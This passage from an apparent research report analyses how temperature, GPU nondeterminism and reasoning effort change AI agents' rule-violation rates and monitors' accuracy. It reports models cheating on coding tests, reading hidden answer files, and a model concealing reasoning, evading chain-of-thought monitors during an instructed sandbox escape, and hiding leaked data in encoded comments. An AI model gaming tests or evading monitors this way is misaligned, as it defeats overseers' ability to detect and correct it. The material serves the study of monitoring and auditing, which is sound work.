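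The claim that the noise didn't depend on temperature is also hard to judge without results for each model. Mistral's violation rate changes little with temperature, so its sampling error should also change little. DeepSeek's sampling error should be less than half as large at T = 0 as at T = 0.6, because violations are rarer at T = 0. If DeepSeek's batches varied as much at both temperatures, sampling error can't fully explain the variation.

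The same data contain better evidence that T = 0 did not make runs repeatable. DeepSeek violated in about 16 of 300 runs (5.3%), whereas a model that always gives the same output to the same prompt would violate in all of its runs or none.

The main temperature effects are too large to be noise of this kind. DeepSeek's 48-point rise is about 15 times the standard error of the difference. Mistral's 17-point range is smaller, but if its violation rate were constant, the gap between the highest and lowest of 11 batches would exceed about 12 points only one time in 20. Mistral's decline is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

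### Cheating that falls as temperature rises

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a second example of a falling violation rate. The researchers gave models an arithmetic puzzle as two Python files, one for the solution and one containing the test. A model could solve the puzzle or edit either file so that a wrong answer passed. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the test passed but the answer was wrong by the original rules. A program can check this exactly, so the results contain no monitor error.

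They compared two models at temperatures 0 and 1:

- A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model cheated in 96.3% of runs at T = 0 and 85.0% at T = 1. It had first trained on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating, and then gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for passing the test.
- A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which had only the reinforcement learning, cheated in 60.7% of runs at T = 0 and 60.0% at T = 1.

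Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the two-stage training concentrated the larger model's probability on a single stereotyped way of cheating, which sampling at T = 1 disrupted. That is plausible, but the models differed in both size and training, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

The measured cheating rate counts an attempt to cheat only if the edited test runs without error. The 11-point fall at T = 1 may therefore mean that the model solved more puzzles honestly, that more of its attempts to cheat failed, or both. A monitor that reads the transcript could reasonably flag failed attempts too, and its flag rate would then fall by less than the measured cheating rate.

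### Top-p and top-k have milder effects

There is less evidence on top-p, and it comes from jailbreak tests. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied temperature, top-p and top-k for two reasoning models. They had trained both models with PreSafe, their safety method that teaches a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack succeeded.

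The attack success rate generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, the rate rose sharply for both models once temperature passed 0.8. The models also became less safe at very high top-p and top-k values.

The likely reason is that top-p can only remove or restore the probability that temperature leaves on unlikely options, which is small when temperature is low. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 in their other evaluations. In the two-option example from the first section, a violation has a 5% probability at T = 1 but only about 0.7% at T = 0.6. At T = 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 removes the violation completely, and raising top-p to 1 restores only the 0.7%. Raising temperature to 1 with top-p at 1 restores the full 5%, and higher temperatures increase it further.

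If this is right, the effect of top-p should grow with temperature, and a study that varies one setting at a time will miss that interaction.

The Llama 2 results also show that top-p can affect stability without affecting the average. In those tests, a higher top-p increased the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts but barely changed the single-response rate. Neither study used agents with tools. Libert and colleagues kept top-p at 1 throughout, so their trading scenario doesn't show how a lower value would have changed DeepSeek's rate.

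### Whether temperature changes the monitor's accuracy

The simplest reading so far is that temperature changes how often the agent commits violations but not the monitor's error rates. The error rates may change too, because temperature also changes the text the monitor reads.

In *Countdown-Code*, the models' method of cheating barely changed with temperature. The 7B model edited the test file in 100% of its cheating runs at T = 0 and 99.96% at T = 1. The 3B model changed the target number in all of its cheating runs at both temperatures and never edited the test file. A monitor that checked only for edits to the test file would catch almost all of the 7B model's cheating and none of the 3B model's at either temperature. For these two models, the monitor's detection rate would depend on how the model had learned to cheat, and temperature would affect only the amount of cheating.

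That case may be unusually simple, since both models had settled on one method. A model with several ways to break a rule could use the rarer ones more often at a higher temperature, and a monitor may be worse at recognising those.

Temperature and top-p could also change the false positive rate. Chen and colleagues compared four candidate judges on responses from three models without PreSafe, using the judges' majority vote as the main standard of correctness. GPT-4o-mini caught 97.8% of the successful attacks, but only 76.8% of its flags were correct. Given its overall accuracy of 85.7%, it must have wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless responses. Yet on one PreSafe model, it flagged only 3.4% of all responses to the same set of harmful requests, so its false positive rate there must have been far lower. A plain refusal is presumably easier to recognise as harmless than a rambling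 answer that gives no real help.

A higher temperature could turn some of those plain refusals into rambling ones, so part of the rise that Chen and colleagues measured above 0.8 might be false alarms. We can't tell from their results, which don't include human labels at each temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a more extreme example from the Generation Exploitation study, whose judge wrongly counted some responses as successful attacks when they contained only special tokens and no words. The developers had to filter these out.

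The problem is simplest in audits that test individual tokens. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) use a fixed scoring rule to detect whether a model was trained on a dataset. They ask the model for the next token in a document twice, once with related documents in the prompt and once without, and record whether the extra context made the prediction right or wrong. Context tends to help with unfamiliar text and interfere with memorised text. With up to 16 positions per document, the method separated familiar from unfamiliar datasets with a mean AUC of 0.95 on 11 models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

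The scoring rule relies on the model's top prediction, which is what greedy decoding returns. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 60% both with and without the context. Greedy decoding gets it right both times, and the rule correctly records no change. At T = 1, one draw is right and the other wrong 48% of the time, and the rule records a change that the context didn't cause. Only about a tenth of positions have a top prediction that depends on context, so sampling adds noise at many positions where greedy decoding would have recorded no change.

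These spurious changes go in both directions equally often, so they would average out over enough queries. But with a fixed number of queries, the same detector should be less accurate at T = 1. This task is different from monitoring an agent, but it shows how the audited model's temperature alone can make an unchanged detector worse.

No experiment in this section both runs a multi-step agent at several temperatures and measures a fixed language-model monitor's errors at each one. The trading scenario varies the temperature but has only one agent turn, and the jailbreak tests use a fixed judge but no agent. Any estimate of how temperature changes a monitor's detection rate on real agent runs is therefore an extrapolation.

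### Why the direction differs

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities of the model's choices, so it should raise the violation rate where the model would usually comply and lower it where the model would usually commit a violation. This explanation fits most of these results, but it is an inference from the temperature formula, and none of the studies tested it directly.

The results mostly fit the idea that raising the temperature makes a model's less likely behavior more common. As temperature rose, violations became more common in DeepSeek and Qwen, which rarely violated at T = 0, and less common in Mistral and the 7B puzzle model, which usually violated. The PreSafe models had learned to refuse, and attacks on them succeeded more often at higher temperatures. The three models with violation rates near zero also fit, but they are weak evidence, because a strong enough preference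 against violating would keep violations too rare to see at any temperature up to 1.

An average over many tasks can combine both effects. Suppose that at T = 1 the 3B puzzle model cheats 80% of the time on three fifths of the puzzles and 30% of the time on the others. Its average is 60%. At T = 0, in the ideal case, it always cheats on the first group and never on the second, so the average is still 60%. But verdict stability, with a perfect monitor, drops from 100% at T = 0 to 64% at T = 1. Khalifa and colleagues don't report results for each puzzle, so this is only one possible way to get their flat average. The Llama 2 data include results for individual prompts, and some success rates fell while others rose, as the explanation predicts.

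The explanation predicts the size of the changes less accurately. Fitting the odds rule from the two-option example to Qwen's 30% at T = 0.7 predicts about 12% at T = 0.3 and 36% at T = 1. The reported results imply at least 16% at T = 0.3 and about 30% at T = 1, so the actual curve rises earlier and then flattens. The rule fits Mistral badly. If Mistral's low of 59% came at T = 1, the rule predicts violations in about 97% of runs at T = 0.1, but the reported rate never exceeded 76%.

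DeepSeek's curve is a further problem. With two options, a violation that starts as the less likely choice should approach 50% as temperature rises and never turn back. DeepSeek's rate peaked at T = 0.6 and then declined. (The peak of 53.3% is itself close enough to 50% to be sampling error.)

A model usually samples many tokens before it reaches a decision, and temperature affects all of them. If a violation requires an unlikely step followed by a likely one, raising the temperature makes the first step more likely and the second less likely, so the violation rate can rise and then fall. There may also be more than two outcomes, such as a different trade or a garbled reply. The two-option rule is therefore a reasonable guide to whether the violation rate will rise or fall, but a poor way to convert a rate from one temperature to another.

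An auditor could test the explanation by sorting tasks into those where the agent usually commits a violation at a low temperature and those where it usually doesn't, then checking whether the two groups' violation rates move closer together at a higher temperature. The auditor would need a fresh set of low-temperature runs for the comparison, because some tasks will land in the "usually violates" group by chance, and their rates will fall when measured again even if the temperature hasn't changed.

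## Why verdicts still vary at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text across runs, even at temperature 0. In the trading scenario, DeepSeek committed a violation in some runs at temperature 0 but not in others. Decoding at this setting is greedy, meaning it always takes the top-scoring token. Since this involves no random draw, the scores themselves must have changed between runs.

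### From a rounding error to a different word

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A language model computes its scores from many sums and often stores the results in BF16, a number format with only two or three significant digits.

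Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of addition changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. The number of requests that arrive together can therefore change the order of addition and the last digits of the scores, even though no information passes between the requests.

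Such a small change usually has no effect because the top token is well ahead, but it can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two greedy runs of the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the software chose it instead. The gap between the two logits had shrunk by about 0.125, which is exactly one rounding step for BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. From then on, the two runs were continuing different texts, so they could diverge further without any more rounding errors.

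Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to how the GPU schedules parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab considers that explanation incomplete. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-identical results, and they argue that no step in a typical model's forward pass depends on which core finishes first. *Stochastic CHAOS*, a 2026 paper, lists both scheduling and batch size as causes, since some software libraries do use order-dependent operations for speed. If Thinking Machines Lab is right, an auditor could get repeatable text from a private server with a fixed batch size, whereas the load on a shared server depends on other users' requests.

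An experiment by Thinking Machines Lab supports the batch explanation. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times, so two randomly chosen completions would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers switched to GPU routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The change slowed processing. In a separate test with a smaller model, the faster of two repeatable versions took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

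A few reruns can miss this variation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt with greedy decoding, first alone and then in four larger batches. In a batch of 8, the output differed from the solo run starting at token 58, but batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as the solo run.

### How often the outcome changes

Different texts can get the same verdict. A monitor would presumably treat "Queens, New York" and "New York City" alike, for example. Models also differ greatly in how often they repeat their text exactly. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models through a commercial service at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

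Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value on about 15% of calls, with the sequence of faults for each problem fixed in advance. When they ran some problems twice on a shared server under identical conditions at T = 0, gpt-oss-20b's answer changed between correct and incorrect on 8% of them.

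*WatchPoint* (2026) compared two set-ups for coding agents that build web projects. Both used the same coding model at T = 0 and differed only in a simulated user, who stepped in after a failed first attempt. The first-attempt results should therefore have been identical, but more than a tenth of the tasks switched between pass and fail.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* covers 60,000 runs on 500 software repair tasks by three models, each in two agent frameworks. At T = 0, the share of tasks that an agent solved had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points across ten passes through the set. If outcomes on different tasks are independent, a standard deviation of s across passes through N tasks implies that the outcomes of two passes differ on an average share of 2Ns² of the tasks. That share is 10% for a standard deviation of 1.0 points and 32% for 1.8 points. These are rough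 estimates, because ten passes don't determine a standard deviation precisely.

| Study | Agent at T = 0 | Tasks run twice or more | Chance that two runs had different outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adeniji and colleagues | Mistral Large 3 | 516 | 1.0% |
| Adeniji and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 432 | 7.9% |
| *WatchPoint* | M2.7 | 980 | 11.5% |
| *WatchPoint* | GLM-5 | 820 | 12.7% |
| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* | Six agents | 500 | 10–32% (estimated) |

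All these figures measure task success, not rule-breaking. They may also include variation from the agents' tools and test environments, such as a command that times out in one run but not the other.

Adeniji and colleagues also used behaviour detectors, which are fixed rules that label each run, for example by whether the agent rechecked a calculation. For the identical reruns, they report agreement only on correctness, so these detectors have no figure comparable to the 8%. Two passes through the same 30 problems under the same settings give a rough idea of how much the labels vary. The rechecking detector flagged 11 of Nemotron 3 Ultra's runs in one pass and 12 in the other, and 8 and 7 of gpt-oss-120b's. A detector for quietly replacing a wrong calculator value flagged 20 and 15 of Nemotron's runs, and 1 and 0 of gpt-oss-120b's. The researchers revised a rule behind that detector during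 the study, so the scoring may explain some of the gap between 20 and 15.

The rechecking labels may have been unstable even though their totals were similar, because a change from 11 to 12 could mean that the label changed on one problem or on as many as 23. The rechecking label is also a poor guide to what the agent did, because its agreement with a human reviewer was only fair after correcting for chance.

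A monitor's verdicts on a shared server can vary at T = 0 for the same reasons as the agent's outputs. The risk is probably small for a classifier that returns a short label, since it has few tokens at which to diverge. That may be why Monteuuis and colleagues saw no drop in the flag rate over ten repeated verdicts when the monitor's temperature was 0. A monitor that writes out its reasoning first generates many more tokens at which a near-tie can occur.

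### How long runs amplify an early difference

The chance of at least one changed token grows with the length of a run. Suppose rounding changes one token in 10,000, independently at each position. A 1,000-token run would then stay identical in about 90% of reruns, while a 20,000-token run would stay identical in about 14%.

Yuan and colleagues found much more variation in models that reason at length. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On the 30 competition problems in AIME'24, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, or just under three problems, compared with 1.71 points for an ordinary model of the same size. Changing the hardware probably causes more variation than changing the batch size alone. With FP32, a more precise number format,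 the variation in AIME'24 accuracy nearly disappeared for every model. The top two tokens were also often nearly tied in the reasoning models, so length may not be the only reason these models varied more.

Agents can amplify small differences further, because a changed word can also change what they do next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two runs at T = 0 in which Qwen3-32B had to modify part of Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

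Greedy decoding (T = 0) delays the point at which two runs first differ, but may not make outcomes more consistent. For DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, runs first differed at a median of token 5 at T = 1 and token 56 at T = 0. Both are very early in a run that contains many tool calls. For all six agents, the standard deviation of the share of tasks solved was at least as high at T = 0 as at the developers' recommended temperature.

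An early difference matters more if one violation leads to others. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with runs of ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in which the model remembered the earlier games. They hid the solution in a file and counted reading it as a hack, which their software could detect with certainty. Three models completed 20 runs each. The models often needed several games to discover the hack, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again in the same run.

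This pattern makes the early part of a run important to the verdict. Suppose a monitor catches each hack half the time, and its errors are independent. It would flag a run with one hack 50% of the time and a run with five hacks 97% of the time. If the agent finds the file early in one run and never finds it in another, even a mediocre monitor will usually give the two runs opposite verdicts, and most of the disagreement will come from the agent's behavior.

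Roth and colleagues found only an association within runs, though. They didn't replay a run with one early token changed, and they didn't study temperature. Once a model has found the file, its location is in the model's context, which alone could explain the repeated hacking. The Django example shows that a small difference at T = 0 can decide whether a run succeeds. Such a difference could plausibly also decide whether a run contains a hack, but neither study traces a rounding error all the way to a verdict.

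### A repeatable run may not be typical

If an auditor removes the numerical variation and the tools behave identically each time, the agent's run will be the same every time at T = 0. That run follows the greedy path, in which the agent takes the top-scoring token at every step. An agent deployed at a higher temperature will take many other paths, and most of its runs may not resemble the greedy one.

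Suppose an agent needs to change a protected file. At T = 1, it asks for permission in 40% of runs, edits the file directly in 30%, and swaps in an edited copy in 30%. The last two actions break the rules, so the agent commits a violation in 60% of runs. If each option begins with a different token, greedy decoding always selects the request for permission, and an audit at T = 0 would find no violations in any number of runs.

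Greedy decoding can also overestimate the violation rate. Suppose an agent has only two options on each task, and at T = 1 it commits a violation 60% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average violation rate at T = 1 is 35%. Greedy decoding would always produce a violation on the first half and never on the second, for an average of 50%.

Repeating the greedy runs doesn't correct this error. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 20.4% of tasks at T = 0 and 31.4% at T = 1 in one of the two frameworks. Each average came from ten passes and had a standard error of about 0.3 points, so for someone planning to use the model at T = 1, the greedy runs would have given a precise estimate that was 11 points too low. The gap can be larger for violations, as it was for DeepSeek in the trading scenario.

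Greedy decoding isn't always misleading. Devstral-2, another coding model, solved 63.8% of tasks at T = 0 and 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 in the same framework, a difference well within the noise. But this was a much smaller change in settings than DeepSWE-preview's.

Numerical variation at T = 0 can't replace sampling, because it mostly affects near-ties. In the protected-file example, the logit for asking permission is about 0.29 higher than for either alternative, so a shift of 0.125, as in the example from Yuan and colleagues, wouldn't change the choice. Reruns on a busy server could therefore vary in wording, and sometimes in outcome, without ever showing behaviour that appears in most deployed runs. A thousand such reruns may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent observations. Variation between greedy reruns suggests that one run isn't enough, but the auditor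 can't use it to work out how much verdicts will vary at the deployment settings.

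## How reasoning effort changes detection and consistency

An agent's reasoning effort can change both what it does and how much of its reasoning a monitor can read. Guan and colleagues scored monitors on agents at several effort levels. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how consistent models are when they reason for longer. Neither study measured how often two runs of the same task get the same verdict at each effort level, so estimating that requires combining their results with some assumptions.

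### How OpenAI scores a monitor

The suite that Guan and colleagues built has 13 evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a post that summarises the research. The evaluations establish what the agent really did in three ways:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the agent's prompt, for example by adding a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer D. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the agent's answer.
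- Process evaluations use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution. An agent that answers correctly almost certainly took one of those routes, and the monitor has to find it in the agent's output.
- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where the result itself reveals the behaviour, such as coding tasks with no honest solution. The monitor has to tell whether the agent misbehaved.

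The outcome-property evaluations are closest to an audit because they cover sabotage, cheating and lying about failed work. The other two mostly test whether an agent's output reveals how it reached an answer, which differs from catching a violation.

The score is the detection rate multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of harmless runs that the monitor correctly passes). A monitor that flips a coin for every run scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A monitor that catches a quarter of violations and never raises a false alarm also scores 0.25, so that score doesn't always mean chance performance. For process evaluations, Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate to 1, which makes the score equal to the detection rate. They do this because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the agent avoided the known routes.

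To predict how many runs a monitor will flag at another effort level, an auditor needs both the detection rate and the true negative rate, because different pairs of rates can give the same score. A score of 0.72 could come from a detection rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 80%, or from 72% and 100%. If 1% of runs contain a violation, the first monitor flags about 21% of all runs, and about 4% of its flags are correct. The second flags about 0.7% of runs, and all of its flags are correct.

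Earlier intervention studies typically sampled the agent at temperature zero and checked whether the hint changed its answer. Guan and colleagues treat the agent as random, because it may sometimes give the hinted answer without seeing the hint. In one of their examples, an agent without the hint guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks that option 85% of the time.

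In that example, the hint caused 94% of the hinted answers (80 out of 85), but researchers can't work that out from the two rates alone. If the hint never makes the hinted answer less likely, the 60-point increase shows only that it caused at least 71% of them (60 out of 85). The monitor therefore gets full credit for detection if it flags at least 71% of the runs with hinted answers. This rule suits an agent whose answers vary, but it gives the same credit whichever of those runs the monitor flags, so a good score on these evaluations is weak evidence that the monitor's verdict on any particular run is right.

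### Longer reasoning gives the monitor more to read

Guan and colleagues ran several OpenAI reasoning models at different effort levels, usually with GPT-5 Thinking at high effort as the monitor. Monitorability scores generally rose as the agents' chains of thought grew longer. Across effort levels, the monitor did better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions. Guan and colleagues describe monitorability as generally quite low when the monitor sees only actions or a short chain of thought, and quite high when it can read the chain of thought at medium to high effort. Developers choose the effort level, so they can raise it to make an agent easier to monitor.

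A longer chain of thought may help the monitor because it gives the agent more places to mention what it is doing. If each paragraph had an independent 10% chance of containing a clear clue, five paragraphs would contain at least one 41% of the time and twenty paragraphs 88% of the time. Real clues aren't independent, and some misbehaviour takes no reasoning. In the Flaky-tools evaluation, the agent's tools fail or essential information is missing, and to misbehave the agent only has to claim that it finished the task. Guan and colleagues found violations there that the monitor had no way to catch. Raising the reasoning effort may do little to make such simple lies easier to detect.

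Longer reasoning also can't help a monitor if the text is uninformative. To test the suite, Guan and colleagues rewarded a model during training for reasoning that was useless for predicting its later actions. The model's score fell, mostly because its chains of thought became much shorter. But partway through training the length levelled off while the score kept falling, and some chains of thought ended up as a single filler word such as "Weasel".

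In another OpenAI experiment, researchers asked the agent a follow-up question after it had responded, such as whether it had used the hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning that the agent wrote before answering. This improved scores, especially at low effort, and asking repeatedly improved them further. Showing the monitor only the agent's answer helped less. Because the original run was already over, the improvement can't have come from a change in the agent's behaviour. But the question pointed the agent directly at the behaviour of interest, so extra reasoning during an ordinary run may help less. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

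Developers could often get a similarly capable agent that is easier to monitor by running a smaller model at higher effort instead of a larger one at low effort. OpenAI found this by training a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, running each at many effort levels, and comparing models with equal average pass rates on science, mathematics and programming tests.

Using the smaller model this way takes more computing per answer and leaves it slightly less capable than the large model would be with the same extra computing. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The comparison still shows that two agents with the same benchmark score can have different detection rates.

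OpenAI found that reasoning models generally monitor better when their own reasoning effort is higher. In its test with o4-mini as the monitor, extra monitor effort helped more when o4-mini could read the agent's chain of thought. An auditor who raises the agent's effort and the monitor's effort together can't tell from the results which change improved detection.

### How far the scores carry over to an audit

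The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The monitors were all OpenAI models, which may be unusually good at reading reasoning from other OpenAI models. Guan and colleagues also didn't calibrate them. Control studies commonly set a monitor's threshold so that it flags a fixed, small share of ordinary traffic, and report the detection rate at that threshold. Without this step, a higher detection rate at high effort could partly reflect monitors flagging long transcripts more readily. The score penalises false alarms, but it barely changes when the true negative rate falls from 99% to 98%, even though that fall would double the number of false alarms in a deployment where violations are rare.

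The true negative rates were also low in many of the outcome-property evaluations. Guan and colleagues trace some of this to the labels. In two sabotage evaluations, the monitor often flagged runs in which the agent tried and failed to sabotage the work. The label counted only successful or serious attempts, so some of these reasonable flags became false positives. The researchers filtered out some of these runs. Any that remain could distort a comparison of effort levels, because an agent that thinks harder may succeed at more of its attempts, and the monitor would then appear to make fewer mistakes without having improved.

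Critics have published a similar objection to the impossible coding tasks. The limits on running time or solution length are scaled down from a reference solution, and a capable model can sometimes meet them honestly. The run is still labelled a hack, so a monitor that correctly passes it is scored as missing a hack. Such honest solutions may be more common at high effort, which would make the measured detection rate too low there. The two labelling problems bias the comparison between effort levels in opposite directions, and their net effect is unclear.

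The same critics object that intervention evaluations score each agent on a different set of questions. A hint that strongly influences one model may not affect another, and the score covers only questions where the hint had a positive effect. The problem probably applies to effort levels as well. An agent that works out the answer properly at high effort may stop following the hint on some questions, which then drop out of the score. The remaining questions, where it still follows the hint after a lot of reasoning, could be easier or harder to monitor than the rest.

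Guan and colleagues drop evaluations in which a model showed too little of the behaviour, which keeps them from drawing conclusions from a few runs. As a result, the suite provides the least evidence about the best-behaved agents, though an auditor may still need to know whether the monitor would catch their rare violations.

### GPT-6 Astra reasons less at the same effort level

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought.

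OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for Astra and Sol on an updated version of the suite from Guan and colleagues. Both models' scores generally rose with the length of the chain of thought. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths, whether monitors read only the chain of thought or everything. Astra scored higher when monitors read only actions.

Most of the gap in chain-of-thought scores arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap largely closed for long chains in three evaluations, including the impossible coding tasks. It persisted in two others, so some evidence was missing even when Astra wrote at length. In one of these two, a patient's own opinion shifted Astra's diagnosis, but Astra's reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of that opinion.

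Comparing chains of equal length helps explain the gap, but developers set the effort level, not the length. At medium effort, Astra's chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower in almost every evaluation. A developer who replaced Sol with Astra and left the setting at "medium" would have a less readable agent, and any detection rate an auditor had measured for Sol at that setting would probably be too high for Astra.

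Some of the differences mean less than they seem to. In a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra was easier to catch from its actions because it hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata. On the impossible coding tasks, Sol had more false positives because its reasoning included temporary hacks that it later reversed. More reasoning can therefore raise the false positive rate as well as the detection rate, because the monitor also reads bad ideas that the agent considered and dropped.

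Individual evaluations can also have very small samples. OpenAI leaves out results with fewer than three positive cases in an outcome-property evaluation. With exactly three, the measured detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. In one evaluation at medium effort, Astra's advantage under actions-only monitoring came mostly from two violations by Sol that the monitor missed.

In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do a harmless coding task while secretly escaping from a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. Astra evaded monitors that read only the chain of thought, especially at lower reasoning effort. At higher effort, it more often exposed the escape by mentioning it. No run evaded the monitor that read everything.

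A second experiment shows that raising the effort doesn't guarantee more written reasoning. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and then checked whether a monitor of its chain of thought caught the successful attacks. The monitor caught all of them when the prompt didn't mention monitoring, but substantially fewer when OpenAI told Astra about the monitor in the prompt, even without asking Astra to evade it. Astra wrote much less reasoning when told about the monitor, and some successful attacks at the highest effort levels contained none. A monitor with the full transcript still caught every attack.

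Two further measurements suggest why Astra can leave so much out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that Astra could, without any written reasoning, solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. The figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, and Sol in 16.1%. Longer chains were harder to control, so high effort should still make hiding more difficult.

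Astra was instructed to misbehave in the sandbox and decoy experiments, so they measure what it can conceal more than what it does by default. OpenAI's other alignment tests found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That last result is a flag rate, so it depends on how many violations the monitor catches as well as how many the model commits. In a hypothetical case where false alarms were negligible and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's violations but only 75% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that violations had fallen by 40%, not 50%. A similar adjustment is needed whenever a new model is both better behaved and harder to monitor.

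### Longer runs are less consistent, but higher effort may not be

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error on each question into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging many runs, because the model tends towards the same wrong answer. Variance is the error from differences between runs. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. At 0 the model makes the same mistakes every time, and at 1 all its error comes from inconsistency.

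One study collected at least 30 responses to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repair with tools) and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as how the model would respond to disconnection. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions with longer average reasoning. On one disconnection question, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every run.

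Questions that prompt long reasoning also tend to be hard, which could explain that pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared runs of the same question, splitting them at that question's median reasoning length (or median number of actions for SWE-bench). The longer runs had a much larger share of variance, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

A model's short and long runs can be equally accurate but differ greatly in consistency. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions and is wrong 20% of the time in both. Its short runs always miss the same two questions, so all the error is bias and any two runs agree. Its long runs have a 20% chance of error on every question, so 80% of the error is variance and two runs disagree on 32% of the questions on average.

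Hägele and colleagues then varied the reasoning budget, using low, medium and high effort for the OpenAI models and token limits for Sonnet 4. On GPQA, a larger budget improved performance and slightly reduced the share of variance for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs.

These results are compatible because one compares runs of different lengths at the same budget, while the other compares different budgets. At a fixed budget, a run's length depends partly on how much difficulty the agent has. An agent that sees a clear solution stops early, while one that gets lost keeps going, and its outcome is less predictable. Raising the budget lets both kinds of run continue for longer, which gives the agent more chances to check its work. Suppose variance makes up 30% of the error in runs of about 2,000 tokens and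 60% in runs of about 6,000. If a higher budget doubles both lengths and lowers the shares to 25% and 55%, the longer runs are still less consistent than the shorter ones at either budget, but both groups are more consistent than they were at the lower budget.

Developers haven't published how reasoning budgets work, but Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger ones help through better backtracking and error correction. They compare this to averaging several attempts. When they averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of runs, variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias didn't change. Agents may benefit less, because they often can't undo actions such as deleting a file or sending a message.

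Comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question doesn't prove that length itself causes inconsistency. Each extra step could add randomness, or an early mistake could make a run both longer and less predictable. If early mistakes are the cause, cutting long runs short wouldn't make the agent more consistent. An auditor therefore can't use results from naturally long runs to predict the effect of raising the effort setting.

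### A larger share of variance can mean steadier verdicts

Error-incoherence is also easy to confuse with instability. Take a single task and count a violation as an error of 1 and a harmless run as 0. If the violation rate is a, the average squared error is also a, and it splits into

a = a² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Dividing the variance by the total gives a share of 1 − a, so the share of variance rises whenever violations become rarer. With a perfect monitor, verdict stability is 1 − 2a(1 − a), which behaves differently:

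| Violation rate | Variance | Variance as a share of error | Verdict stability |
|---|---|---|---|
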